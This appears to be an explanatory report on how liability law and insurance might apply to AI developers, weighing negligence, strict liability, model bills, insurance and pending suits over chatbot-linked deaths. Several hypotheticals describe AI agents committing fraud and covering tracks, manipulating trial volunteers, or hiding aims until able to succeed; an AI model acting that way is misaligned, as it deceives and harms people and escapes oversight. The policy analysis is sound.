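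This is a good answer for a model that no careful company would release, but it is less convincing about pace and scale. A company might make twenty defensible releases in a year and run a hundred times as many agents as it did the year before. The total risk could be large even if a jury would not call any single decision careless. Judges may also refuse to let a jury consider whether merely making a product was negligent. The American Law Institute's Restatement, an influential summary of American tort law that Ramakrishnan cites, allows judges to do this where the wider social consequences matter.

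Weil also argues that negligence gives companies a reason to adopt established safety practices, while strict liability, which makes them pay for every harm they cause, gives them a reason to invent better ones as well. Van der Merwe and colleagues agree that strict liability gives the clearest incentive to go beyond what regulators require. They add that negligence has some of the same effect, because courts tend to hold it against a company if it falls behind industry standards.

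### What the victim has to prove

Under negligence, a victim has to prove that the company was careless and that the carelessness caused the injury. The second part can be hard. Suppose the developer skipped the $1 million safeguard and the disaster happened. The safeguard would have halved the risk, so there is only an even chance that it would have prevented this particular disaster. Civil courts normally require a victim to show that the carelessness more likely than not caused the injury, so a victim could lose even after proving that the company was careless and that its model did the damage.

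Weil makes the same argument about testing, since it is hard to show that one more test would have caught the flaw. Ramakrishnan replies that judges have often relaxed the rule when it would defeat a whole class of deserving victims. They did so for people with asbestos-related cancers, who could rarely prove which company's asbestos was to blame. In a 1998 case, Judge Guido Calabresi went further, reasoning that if an act was negligent because it made a certain kind of accident more likely, and that accident then happened, a jury may conclude that the act caused it. The victim of the skipped safeguard could win under that approach, though not every court would follow it.

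Proving carelessness can also be expensive when the developer holds the evidence. Ramakrishnan suggests that a clear malfunction, such as a chatbot encouraging a teenager to commit suicide, should be enough on its own to get a case to a jury. The developer could still try to persuade the jury that it had been careful.

A Rhode Island bill that Weil helped design, Senate Bill 358, would take away that defence. Suppose a user tells an AI agent to start a profitable business, and the agent sends fraudulent emails, steals people's identities and covers its tracks. The developer would have to pay if the victims showed that the same conduct by a human would be a tort, and that neither the user nor any company that modified the model intended it or could have foreseen it. The two proposals would treat many cases alike, but they differ when a developer took every reasonable precaution. That may be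 more common with AI than with most products, because even the developers do not fully understand their models.

Negligence law also gives people only limited protection against purely financial or emotional harm, and better evidence would not change that. If a company carelessly built an AI sales agent that then cheated a customer, the customer might have no negligence claim. Ramakrishnan wants courts to extend the duty of care to AI conduct that would be a crime or a deliberate tort if a person did it.

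### Treating a model as a product

Product liability falls somewhere between negligence and strict liability. Courts judge many designs by weighing their risks against their usefulness, which is close to negligence. But some courts hold a maker liable if its product is less safe than consumers expect, however careful the maker was. Whether software counts as a product is unsettled. Van der Merwe and colleagues thought in 2024 that most courts would say no, but some courts have since said yes, including the first to rule on the question for an AI chatbot.

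The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, has drafted a bill that any state could pass. The *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* would class every frontier model as a product and its developer as the manufacturer. To decide whether a model was defective, a court would consider how well the developer had tested it and protected it from theft, and whether a person could have stopped the model in time. An off switch that nobody could realistically use would not be enough. Developers would have to keep test results and logs for at least six years, and a court could hold missing records against them, which would help victims who cannot see what happened inside the company.

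Ramakrishnan objects to relying on product law mainly because it covers only products that a company sells or distributes. It would probably not apply if a thief stole a model, if a developer lent one to an outside tester, or if the company used it only internally, as OpenAI did in July. Negligence law can cover all of these cases. The bill classifies models as products but does not specify whether internal use counts as distribution, so Hugging Face might gain little from it.

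Courts could extend product liability law to free, non-commercial releases, but that might make the wrong people liable. Everyone who distributes a defective product can be liable for it, so the law might also cover a hobbyist who downloaded a flawed model and built an app on it.

### Treating AI like explosives

Activities already under strict liability, such as blasting, remain dangerous however carefully people do them. Porcaro (2026) argues in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* that the July breaches put advanced AI in this group. Developers themselves say that their models are getting better at hacking and that no safeguard is perfect. But courts have usually applied strict liability to physical injury and damage, and the breaches involved data. They also seldom apply it to someone who has sold a dangerous thing. The latest Restatement excludes anything in common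 use, which could become a problem if many more companies build powerful models.

Legislatures can set different liability rules. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute published a second model bill, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*. It would make frontier developers strictly liable if a model killed at least 100 people, seriously injured at least 500, significantly disrupted critical infrastructure or did more than $1 billion of property damage. The deaths, injuries and damage could come from one event or build up over twelve months. Victims would not have to prove carelessness or a defect, and the developer could not argue in its defense that the model had acted on its own. If several developers had contributed to a model, a victim could recover the whole amount from any of them. A developer that published a model for anyone to download would be liable for foreseeable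 catastrophes over the next five years.

Businesses that only use a model would not be liable under the act, and developers could not use contracts to make them pay. The Future of Life Institute's main reason, given in its companion paper *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), is that a few companies hold the evidence about design, training and safety, so victims "can't prove what they can't see".

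Ramakrishnan doubts that anyone can define a dangerous model clearly enough for such a rule. A model that can attack a power grid by itself is plainly dangerous, but one that finds flaws in software could help either an attacker or a defender. The bill avoids much of this difficulty by applying only after the harm, when a model that has helped to kill 100 people is clearly dangerous. But it does not account for a model's benefits to others. If a freely available model helped defenders stop fifty attacks and helped criminals carry out one, its developer would pay for the harm from that attack and earn nothing for helping to stop the others. Whether a developer could pay for harms as large as those the bill covers is a separate question.

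Other critics object to broader versions of strict liability. Henderson (2026), in *Rethinking Robot Liability*, points out that an AI treadmill and an AI demolition robot are not equally dangerous and should not fall under one rule. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, argues that victims could end up worse off. Many already have health insurance that would pay for their injuries. If AI companies had to insure against the same injuries, they would raise prices to cover the second policy, and the extra safety might not be worth the cost to customers.

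Neither objection weighs much against a rule limited to catastrophes. Henderson favors special legislation for AI that could cause one, and a rule that applied so rarely would overlap little with everyday insurance. Abraham and Sharkey, in *Untangling AI Liability*, also expect different uses of AI to need different rules. A sensible division might leave everyday injuries to negligence and product law and keep strict liability for the largest harms, though past experience is least informative about those.

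### What happened when the law changed for doctors

It is hard to measure whether liability makes people careful, because almost everyone is already subject to it. Researchers therefore compare places where the law changed with places where it did not. In American medicine, for example, patients can sue for careless treatment, but a number of states have capped the damages for pain and suffering. If the threat of lawsuits makes hospitals safer, a cap should make them less safe.

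The best evidence that liability makes people more careful comes from *The deterrent effect of tort law* (Zabinski and Black, 2022), which studied hospitals in Florida, Georgia, Illinois, South Carolina and Texas. All five states introduced caps on malpractice damages between 2003 and 2005. The study measured safety by preventable adverse events, as defined by a federal health agency. It compared the change in each state with the change over the same years in states without new caps, to remove the effect of national trends in medicine. By this comparison, preventable events became more common after the caps. The increase appeared in certain non-fatal events, and a separate study by Moghtaderi, Farmer and Black found no evidence that caps affected deaths.

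A finding of no effect is hard to interpret, because a cap may not reduce what hospitals pay by much, and if it doesn't, there is no reason to expect them to behave differently. Avraham (2007), in *An Empirical Study of the Impact of Tort Reforms on Medical Malpractice Settlement Payments*, examined more than 100,000 settlements from 1991 to 1998 and found that caps on pain and suffering awards reduced both the number of settlements and their average size. But Sharkey (2005) studied jury verdicts from 22 states in 1992, 1996 and 2001 and found that caps made no statistically significant difference to total compensation. Sharkey attributes this to larger awards for lost income and medical bills, which made up for the smaller awards for pain.

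Frakes and Jena (2014), in *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality?*, used national hospital and health survey data from 1979 to 2008 and concluded that the liability system improved care modestly at best. They suggested this was because courts mostly judge doctors by what other doctors customarily do. A cap on damages limits what doctors can be made to pay for falling below that standard but doesn't change the standard. This gives some support to Weil's worry about negligence. If courts judge AI developers by industry custom, lawsuits may bring the worst companies up to the usual level without raising that level.

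There is also a little evidence on whether liability affects how much of a risky activity people do. *What are the health consequences associated with differences in medical malpractice liability laws?* describes work in which states whose laws put doctors at less risk of a lawsuit had higher rates of shoulder surgery among patients on Medicare, the federal insurance scheme for older people. But Moghtaderi and colleagues found that heart procedures did not become more common after caps on damages, and probably became less so. Malpractice law may therefore affect how often surgeons operate as well as how carefully, but not in a consistent direction.

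No-fault car insurance offers another test of whether liability makes people careful. In the American states and other places that adopted it, injured people claim from their own insurer and lose some of their right to sue the driver who hit them, so drivers might take less care. A review on the legal website Jotwell counts nearly a dozen studies of this question and describes the results as mixed, with several of the statistically more sophisticated studies finding no effect. This may be because careless drivers also risk death, injury and prison, and the threat of a lawsuit may add little. The leaders of an AI company are usually far from the people their models might hurt, so they don't share the physical danger that gives drivers a reason to be careful.

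The history of vaccines suggests that liability can also be too strong. Lawsuits drove some manufacturers out of the American market, and in 1986 Congress shielded the rest from most claims and set up a compensation fund. The law professor Nora Freeman Engstrom, whom Ramakrishnan cites, credits the shield with reviving the market, encouraging research and partly stabilising prices. Frontier developers are probably less likely to leave the market, because they expect much larger profits than vaccine makers did. But a developer could still withdraw a useful feature, such as medical advice.

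### Publicity as a punishment

A lawsuit can hurt a company even if the damages are small, because it may reveal what managers knew. Ramakrishnan sees this as an advantage of negligence liability, since a victim who must prove carelessness has a reason to look for it. Lawyers' investigations have helped to start car recalls, for example. Ramakrishnan also quotes a book by the law professor Brian Fitzpatrick, which reports that several studies found that the risk to a company's reputation deters it more than the money it might lose in court.

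A 1993 study by the economists Jonathan Karpoff and John Lott looked at companies accused of fraud. Their share prices fell by far more than the likely fines and damages could explain, and Karpoff and Lott attributed most of the loss to reputation. But customers and investors are the usual victims of fraud, so they have good reason to avoid a company that commits it. In 2005 Karpoff, Lott and Eric Wehrly looked at companies that had broken environmental laws, where the victims are mostly other people. Those companies' share prices fell by only about as much as the legal penalties.

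Weil similarly argues that, in markets generally, users who suffer harm can switch to a competitor, but bystanders can't because they were never customers. If a chatbot harms its own users, its developer may lose a good deal of business. If an agent breaks into a stranger's computers, the developer's customers may not mind much, and some may even be impressed. Court-awarded damages therefore probably have to provide most of the incentive to prevent harm to bystanders.

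### Disasters too rare to count

The hospital studies were possible because preventable injuries happen often enough to count, but the $5 billion harm is too rare for such studies. The expected rate is one disaster in every 1,000 releases without the safeguard and one in every 2,000 with it. A researcher would need tens of thousands of releases under each rule to detect the difference reliably, and dozens of disasters would happen in the meantime.

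Researchers could instead count more common things, such as near misses or the time companies spend on testing. That would be useful, but it assumes that whatever prevents small harms also prevents large ones. Weil, who would rely on liability more than almost anyone else in this debate, accepts that this could be wrong, because the cheapest ways to avoid ordinary lawsuits may do much less to prevent a catastrophe. For example, a company could train its chatbot to be very careful about medicine and still run its most dangerous tests in a poorly secured sandbox.

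The studies also come from fields where someone can usually pay for the harm. Most doctors and drivers are insured, and an ordinary claim does not come close to bankrupting a large hospital. A $5 billion claim would be serious for even the richest AI developer, and some of the harms that worry Weil and Ramakrishnan would cost a trillion dollars or more.

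## What happens when the harm is larger than the company can pay?

If a court orders a company to pay more than it has, the company goes bankrupt and its victims share what is left. Economists call such a company judgment-proof, even though it may pay part of what it owes. The law also deters such a company less, because a company that could never pay for all the harm from a disaster has less reason to prevent it.

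### A company can lose only what it has

Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) gives the standard account. Someone with $30,000 will treat a possible liability of $100,000 like one of $30,000, because $30,000 is the most they can lose. Shavell applies the same reasoning to an electric utility with $100 million in assets that could build a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars in damage. The utility may build a plant that is too dangerous to be worth having, and then spend too little on running it safely.

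Suppose a company spends x on safety, which leaves a probability p(x) of an accident. Under strict liability it pays for any harm it causes, but only until its assets run out. If the harm is larger than the assets, the expected costs are:

cost to society = x + p(x) × harm

cost to the company = x + p(x) × assets

Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer with $5 billion in assets that might cause a catastrophe costing $200 billion. The risk of catastrophe is 2% if the developer does nothing, and it can reduce that risk by choosing one of three safety regimes.

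| Safety regime | Price | Risk that remains | Expected cost to the company | Expected cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $100 million | $4 billion |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1.05 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $0.4 billion |

The company would buy the basic regime, although the comprehensive one would be best for society. Moving from basic to advanced would cost $40 million and save potential victims $1 billion on average, but it would save the company only $25 million.

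A company with more than $8 billion in assets would choose the advanced regime, and one with more than $37.5 billion would choose the comprehensive one. That is less than a fifth of the harm, so a company can have good reason to prevent a catastrophe even if it couldn't pay for all of it. But this depends on safety being cheap. If the comprehensive regime cost $800 million, society would still be slightly better off with it, but a company would need $187.5 billion in assets before it chose that regime.

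### Why negligence does a little better

Under a negligence rule, if juries accepted the advanced regime as reasonable care, the company could spend $50 million on it and face no liability. The basic regime would cost the company $60 million on average, so it would choose the advanced one, which it would not do under strict liability. Shavell proved more generally that companies start taking proper care at a lower level of wealth under negligence than under strict liability, because proper care frees them from liability instead of only making it less likely.

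The advantage of negligence is smaller than it looks. A court that applied the Hand formula to these figures would find that the comprehensive regime costs $150 million more than the advanced one and prevents another $800 million of expected harm, so reasonable care requires it. But a company with $5 billion would not spend $200 million to avoid an expected liability of $50 million. It would buy the basic regime and risk being sued. It would need $30 billion before the comprehensive regime was worth buying, not much less than the $37.5 billion it would need under strict liability. Ramakrishnan says that negligence gives this company a significant incentive to adopt both of the better regimes, depending on how closely courts' idea of reasonable care follows the reduction in risk. On these figures, the company has that incentive only for the advanced regime.

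Negligence has a clearer advantage over strict liability when a company must choose between two releases that could each ruin it. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer with less than $1 trillion that can release a model in two ways. Each carries a 1% risk of disaster, but the damage would be $1 trillion in one case and $5 trillion in the other, and the more dangerous release is more profitable. Under strict liability the developer would choose the more dangerous release, because it would lose everything in either disaster. Under negligence, choosing the safer release might persuade a jury that the developer had been careful. The company's lawyers could also tell its leaders that good testing offers some protection from ruin, an argument they could not make under strict liability.

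*On the Judgment Proof Problem* reaches the opposite conclusion for precautions that cost money, where strict liability leads to more care. Shavell had assumed, for simplicity, that care takes effort rather than money. If it costs money, a company that goes bankrupt would have lost that money to its victims anyway, so some of its safety spending is in effect free. But the saving occurs only if the disaster happens. For a 1% risk, it would reduce the real cost of the $10 million regime by about $100,000, so it probably makes little difference to rare catastrophes.

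### Which developers could pay?

In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) asks whether AI companies could survive an unexpected $20 billion liability. Trout, who works for a company that underwrites AI risks, chose that figure as roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could all pay it, since each had net assets of hundreds of billions of dollars. Smaller developers such as Mistral and Cohere probably could not.

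OpenAI's ability to pay was harder to judge. Investors valued it at $300 billion in March 2025, but by one estimate it had lost $5 billion the year before, and much of its value lay in software, a brand and staff who could leave. Investors might have given it the money to compensate victims, or they might have panicked. By autumn 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were both planning to sell shares to the public, so the 2025 figures are out of date. But a valuation mostly reflects the profits that investors expect, and a disaster would reduce it just when victims needed the money.

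Trout concludes that being judgment-proof, or unable to pay the damages owed, is not the main problem for the largest developers. That seems right for a harm of $20 billion, a figure Trout chose to match what insurers can cover. But a catastrophe could cost much more, and a harm of $1 trillion would exceed the 2025 net assets of any of these companies.

The problem already exists on a smaller scale. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) describes start-ups that sell automated legal help to thousands of people who cannot afford a lawyer. A human lawyer's mistake usually hurts one client, but the same mistake in an AI system could hurt all of its users at once. The company may not have enough money to compensate even a fraction of them, and many of these companies also limit their liability in their terms of service.

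### Gambling for resurrection

A company that is close to bankruptcy for other reasons may take risks that a healthy company would refuse. Economists call this gambling for resurrection.

Suppose an AI company has $1 billion left and must repay $2 billion next year. If it carries on carefully, its lenders will take the $1 billion and its owners will get nothing. It could instead rush out a new model, with a 10% chance of making the company worth $5 billion and a 90% chance of leaving it worth nothing. On average the gamble halves the value of the company, to $500 million. But if it succeeds, the owners keep $3 billion after repaying the debt, so the gamble is worth $300 million to them. If the model fails and harms strangers, that harm costs the owners nothing, because their shares will already be worthless. Lenders can protect themselves by writing limits into their loans, but bystanders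 have no contract with the company.

A profitable company has reason to be more careful than the judgment-proof calculation suggests, because bankruptcy would also cost its owners their future profits. If the developer in Ramakrishnan's example had $5 billion in assets and its owners expected another $35 billion in profits, they would have $40 billion to lose and would choose the comprehensive regime.

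Trout describes a model by the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric that includes both effects. A company may take even more care than one that could pay in full if a lawsuit is the main threat to its survival. If poor profits are the main threat, it takes less care than would be expected from the judgment-proof problem alone. Some evidence fits this, as companies with low profit margins tend to have less safe products or more injuries at work, although a shortage of money for safety could also explain that.

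Trout thinks poor profits are the greater worry for AI start-ups, because those that fall behind their rivals may lose their investors. OpenAI's 2024 projections implied that it could lose $14 billion in 2026. A large valuation may therefore not make a company cautious if the valuation depends on winning the race. Trout doubts that Altman or Musk would behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash for accidents. This is only a hunch, but it fits the evidence on optimism and racing better than the assumption that leaders carefully weigh every possible court judgment.

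### Punishing near misses

If a company could not pay for a catastrophe, a court could make it pay extra for smaller accidents that suggest a catastrophe was possible. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil describes a drug company that uses an AI system to run a clinical trial. The system can't find enough volunteers, so it manipulates people into taking part, and some suffer terrible side effects. Ordinary damages would cover their injuries. Weil would add punitive damages for the risk the company took by using a system that could deceive people, since a more capable one might have waited for a chance to do something much worse.

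Penalizing near misses works only if they are much more common than catastrophes. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. If there were 1,000 near misses for each catastrophe, a penalty of $1 billion each time would add up to the full harm. If there were only ten, each penalty would have to be $100 billion, which would bankrupt many developers. Weil accepts this limit, and says that if near misses are rare, governments may need to approve AI systems before release, as they do with drugs.

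The AI systems that worry Weil most may cause no small accidents for a court to punish, because they could hide their aims until they were able to succeed. After a near miss, a court would have to estimate how likely a catastrophe had been and how bad it would have been, and Weil admits that nobody yet has a reliable way to do this.

American law limits punitive damages even when a victim can prove malice or recklessness. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) the Supreme Court said that few awards of ten or more times the victim's compensation would be constitutional. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) it ruled that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a company for harming people outside the lawsuit. It allowed courts to consider potential harm, but only to the person suing.

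If Hugging Face sued OpenAI and proved a loss of $10 million, it could probably win no more than about $90 million in punitive damages. The jury could not add money for the danger to hospitals or power companies that the agents never reached. Weil's proposal would therefore probably need new legislation, perhaps creating a fine paid to the government, though courts can strike down excessive fines too.

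### Making companies buy insurance

Liability insurance could make a company pay for a disaster in advance, through its premiums, but a judgment-proof company has little reason to buy it. If the person with $30,000 bought cover for the full $100,000, 70% of the premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on others. Shavell therefore considers making insurance compulsory, as most American states do for drivers.

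If the law made Ramakrishnan's developer insure against the whole $200 billion, and the insurer charged exactly the expected loss, the premium would be $2 billion with the basic regime, $1 billion with the advanced one and $200 million with the comprehensive one. The company would choose the comprehensive regime, at a total cost of $400 million.

But the insurer has to be able to tell which regime the company has adopted. If it could not, it would have to assume the worst and charge $4 billion whatever the company did. The company would then gain nothing from safety spending, so it would not buy even the basic regime, which it would have bought without insurance. The premium might also stop the company from building a model that was worth the risk.

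Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, considers a simpler rule that requires a company to own a certain amount of assets before it may do something dangerous. This may exclude companies that could have paid for the expected harm. In an example from Shavell's earlier paper, a chemical plant might have an expected accident cost of $100,000, but a rule requiring $2 million in assets would exclude an owner who was willing and able to pay that $100,000. A similar rule for AI could allow only a few very large companies to develop it.

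### When insurers make companies safer

Insurance also weakens the incentive to be careful, because somebody else pays for the accident, a problem called moral hazard. Trout argues that insurers improve safety only when they reduce risk by more than moral hazard increases it. They can charge careful customers less, inspect customers, refuse to cover risky ones, or pay for safety research. American car insurers, for example, fund an institute that crash-tests vehicles. One study found that drivers who let their insurer monitor them were safer than average to begin with and then became 30% safer.

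Insurers can also reduce claims without reducing harm. Those that cover employers against discrimination suits have mostly coached them on how to avoid being sued. Trout thinks insurers could do less of this under strict liability, because a company cannot escape liability by appearing careful. So Ramakrishnan's case for negligence is strongest when companies are uninsured, and it would be much weaker if the law required them to insure fully.

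Trout expects insurance to help most with rare, large accidents that hurt strangers, because customers do little to punish a company for them and managers tend to ignore them. But if a law requiring insurance covered many companies, set the minimum cover at only about $100 million and allowed exclusions, insurers would leave out catastrophes. The largest developers would also use captives, which are insurance companies they own.

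Trout prefers a rule requiring each of the few most advanced developers to have at least $2 billion of cover for named catastrophes, from a financially strong insurer that it does not own. Such cover is unlikely to exist at first. Insurers told Trout that they might cover a few hundred million dollars for a yearly premium of 6 to 10%, but that much less would be available above $500 million. The developers might therefore have to set up a mutual, an insurer that its customers own. If they refused, the government could make existing insurers provide the cover together. A mutual that inspected its members would do part of an outside auditor's job, and would have its own money at stake.

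This might improve safety, but it would not solve the judgment-proof problem. If a $2 billion policy paid out after the developer in Ramakrishnan's example had used up its own $5 billion, $7 billion would be at stake, which is still below the $8 billion at which it would choose the advanced regime. A $20 billion policy would bring the total to $25 billion, which is not enough for the comprehensive regime. Most of the benefit would have to come from the insurer's inspections and conditions, and the size of the policy would matter mainly because it gave the insurer a reason to impose them.

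### Lessons from cyber insurance

Insurers have sold cover against hacking for years, and their record is not very encouraging. In a 2025 paper that Trout discusses, Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff argue that these insurers have struggled to work out how risky each company is, so premiums depend heavily on things that are easy to check, such as its size and industry. Insurers have also hired lawyers whose advice helped companies keep damaging findings out of court, which reduced the companies' liability while increasing the risk of harm. Schwarcz and Wolff expect the same problems with AI, where the risks change faster and insurers have less experience.

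Trout replies that insurers can require specific precautions even when they cannot measure the overall risk. Many cyber insurers, for example, will not cover a company unless its staff use a second proof of identity when they log in. A crude premium can also help, even if it does not depend on how carefully a developer tests its models. If the premium rose with every extra million users or agents, the developer would have a reason to expand more slowly. Negligence law does little about the pace of expansion, so charging such a premium may be the most useful thing an insurer could do without much expertise in AI.

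For now, insurers are mostly trying to avoid the risk. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, published optional clauses that exclude harm caused by generative AI from general business policies (National Law Review, *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers*). One clause excludes injury, property damage and harms such as defamation, and another excludes injury and damage from a company's finished products and completed work (National Law Review, *The AI Exclusion Wave*). The insurer Berkley went further, excluding claims that arise from any actual or alleged use, deployment or development of AI by anyone. Such broad exclusions may be hard to enforce, because courts usually interpret an ambiguous policy in the customer's favour.

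The largest developers want to buy billions of dollars of cover, but the head of the AI insurer Testudo told reporters that it "just doesn't exist on planet Earth", according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. Munich Re, one of the world's largest reinsurers, offers up to $50 million of cover for errors by AI models. Specialist insurers put the biggest companies' potential liabilities in the tens or hundreds of billions of dollars, though they benefit from making the risk sound large. The broker Marsh objects to the exclusions and says it will advise clients to buy from insurers that do not use them.

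The July incident shows how uneven existing insurance cover might be. *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), an article by the London law firm Stewarts, says that a victim's cyber policy may still pay, because such policies usually cover a break-in whoever or whatever carried it out. The developer's own cyber policy is less likely to cover what its agents did to others. Its policy for professional errors might, but usually only if the claimant alleged that the company itself had done something wrong. A company that insists its agents acted alone may therefore weaken its own insurance claim.

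### The state and the nuclear example

If neither the company nor its insurer can pay, governments usually step in, because they find it hard to refuse help to disaster victims or to let an important industry collapse. Companies know this, so the prospect of a rescue can make them less careful, much as insurance does. Hindustan Times reports that some people in the AI and insurance industries are already asking the American government to cover part of the liability.

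Trout has proposed that the government charge developers for this protection according to their risk and spend the money on safety. In principle, developers would then pay for harms that no private insurer would cover. But the federal flood insurance program has struggled to charge the right price, and the government charges a flat rate for backing terrorism insurance, and only after an attack. Pricing the risk of an untested AI model would probably be even harder.

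In *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, Tran (2026) expects private insurers to handle smaller, easily identified AI harms, with the state perhaps acting as reinsurer for nuclear-scale disasters. But Tran questions whether taxpayers should support private companies whose products, unlike vaccines, do not clearly benefit everyone. A national scheme might also leave out foreign victims, even though an AI system can harm people in many countries at once.

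Nuclear power is the usual model for sharing such risks. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, American plant operators must buy private insurance. If an accident costs more than the insurance covers, every reactor operator in the country must pay into a shared pool, up to a fixed amount each. The operator's liability stops there, and Congress decides what to do about any remaining losses. In 2024 the insurance and the pool came to roughly $16 billion. The government originally promised to cover part of the cost, but phased this out, partly because it might have made operators careless. The pool gives each operator a reason to care about the others' safety, because it may have to pay for their accidents.

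An earlier paper by Trout, *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), proposes something similar for frontier developers. They alone would be liable for the worst AI accidents, whether or not they had been careful, but only up to a limit. Making one company liable would reduce the number of lawsuits and make insurance cheaper. Trout would set the limit well above what the developer could pay by itself and require insurance for the difference.

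A limit of this kind need not remove the incentive to be safe. In Ramakrishnan's example, a $40 billion limit would make the company choose the comprehensive regime if it had to insure up to the limit and its premium fell when its risk did. With a $16 billion limit, it would choose only the advanced regime. But $40 billion is twice what Trout thinks commercial insurers could cover for one company, so developers would need a shared pool or help from the government.

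Weil objects that a limit on liability makes sense only if the main purpose of liability is to compensate victims, whereas for AI its purpose should be to prevent catastrophes. Nuclear operators also have to follow detailed federal safety rules, so reactor safety does not depend on the fear of lawsuits. Weil thinks regulators know how to make a reactor safe but nobody could yet write equivalent rules for the most advanced AI. If that is right, a low limit would be more dangerous for AI than for nuclear power, because AI developers would have less to fear from lawsuits and no proven safety rules to follow.

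## Have people harmed by AI systems been able to win in court?

By early December 2026, several families had settled lawsuits against AI companies over harm to their children, but no jury had decided any of the main cases. In many of them, a judge had yet to decide whether the claim could go ahead.

Someone who sues an AI developer for negligence in the United States has to prove that the developer owed them a duty of care, that it fell short, that this caused the harm, and that the law compensates harm of that kind. In a product liability case, they have to prove that the product was defective instead of proving that the developer fell short. Developers can contest each of these points. They can also argue that the whole claim is blocked by the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects free speech, or by Section 230, a federal statute that protects online services from lawsuits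 over what their users post.

### The first ruling on a chatbot

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, began using the Character.AI app in April 2023 and became deeply attached to one of its chatbots, which played a character from *Game of Thrones*. He died by suicide in February 2024. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that made the app, its two founders and Google.

The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case. To decide such a request, a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual claims are true and asks only whether they would add up to a valid case. The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2025) therefore gives Garcia's account of Sewell's life, which was never tested at trial.

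The defendants mainly argued that the app was not a product and that the First Amendment protected what its chatbots wrote. Moody's *Section 230 immunity for AI chatbot lawsuits 2026* explains that the judge let the product claims go ahead because they concerned the app's features, such as its lack of an age check, rather than the ideas its chatbots expressed. The judge also said she was "not prepared to hold" that a language model's output is speech. FIRE, a free-speech group, calls her analysis cursory in its summary, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*. However, according to AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct When Role Playing Chatbots Allegedly Harm Minors*, the company's lawyers could point to many decisions dismissing claims that a media company's speech had led a young person to suicide or homicide.

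Garcia's claims against Google also survived. She alleged that in 2021 Google refused to release an earlier chatbot by Character.AI's founders after employees warned that users might read too much meaning into its words. Google later supplied Character.AI with computing power. The judge thought this could support an inference that Google knew the app was defective. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, objects that at this stage the judge could not consider any evidence from Google about what it had fixed since 2021. The judge dismissed only the claim that the defendants had intentionally caused emotional distress, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*.

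In January 2026 the defendants agreed to settle Garcia's case and four others from New York, Colorado and Texas (Duffy, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*, 2026). The terms were not available, so outsiders cannot tell whether the payments were large enough to matter to a company as large as Google. Google had always said that Character.AI was a separate company and that it had no part in designing the model (Los Angeles Times, *Google and Character.AI to settle lawsuits alleging chatbots harmed teens*, 2026). Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October (CBS News, *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*, 2026).

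The settlement also ended any chance that an appeals court would review the ruling, and other courts do not have to follow a single trial judge. Lawyers still disagree about what she decided. The National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) reports that she found the chatbot to be a product. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, written from the defence side, describes the question as still open. The disagreement is understandable, because she ruled only on whether the claims about the app's design could proceed.

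### The cases against OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and was soon discussing suicidal thoughts with it. After his death, his parents sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in August 2025. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged him and gave him detailed instructions.

Seven more suits against OpenAI followed on November 6, and others came in December. In February 2026 a San Francisco court coordinated twelve of the cases, including the Raines'. In a California coordinated proceeding, one court handles many similar cases together and can pick one to try first. The result of that trial tends to guide settlement talks in the rest (Batt, *Social Media Giants on Trial in California as Courts Revisit Tech Immunity*, 2026). Five of the eight cases described in the plaintiffs' request to the court involve deaths, of people aged 16 to 48, according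 to a summary in The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026).

The coordinated cases had not produced a verdict by the end of November, when KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026) described the families in a San Francisco courtroom, where they were learning whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible. Similar litigation over social media suggests they may wait a long time. It includes thousands of cases dating back to 2021, but the first trial in the California proceeding began only in January 2026.

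People continue to sue AI developers. On October 16 Tech Justice Law (2026), a group that represents plaintiffs, announced three new cases against OpenAI, one over the death of a 15-year-old. In November the parents of a 13-year-old girl sued Google over its Gemini chatbot.

### Could OpenAI have known what a gunman would do?

Duty, the first step, is hardest to establish for victims of someone else's crime. Several suits seek to hold OpenAI liable for the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, and one plaintiff alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the attack. OpenAI answers that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the shooting, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

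In October, OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss three of the suits, arguing that it is not liable for the criminal use of factual information (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). The plaintiffs amended their claims, and OpenAI asked again for dismissal on November 25 (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*).

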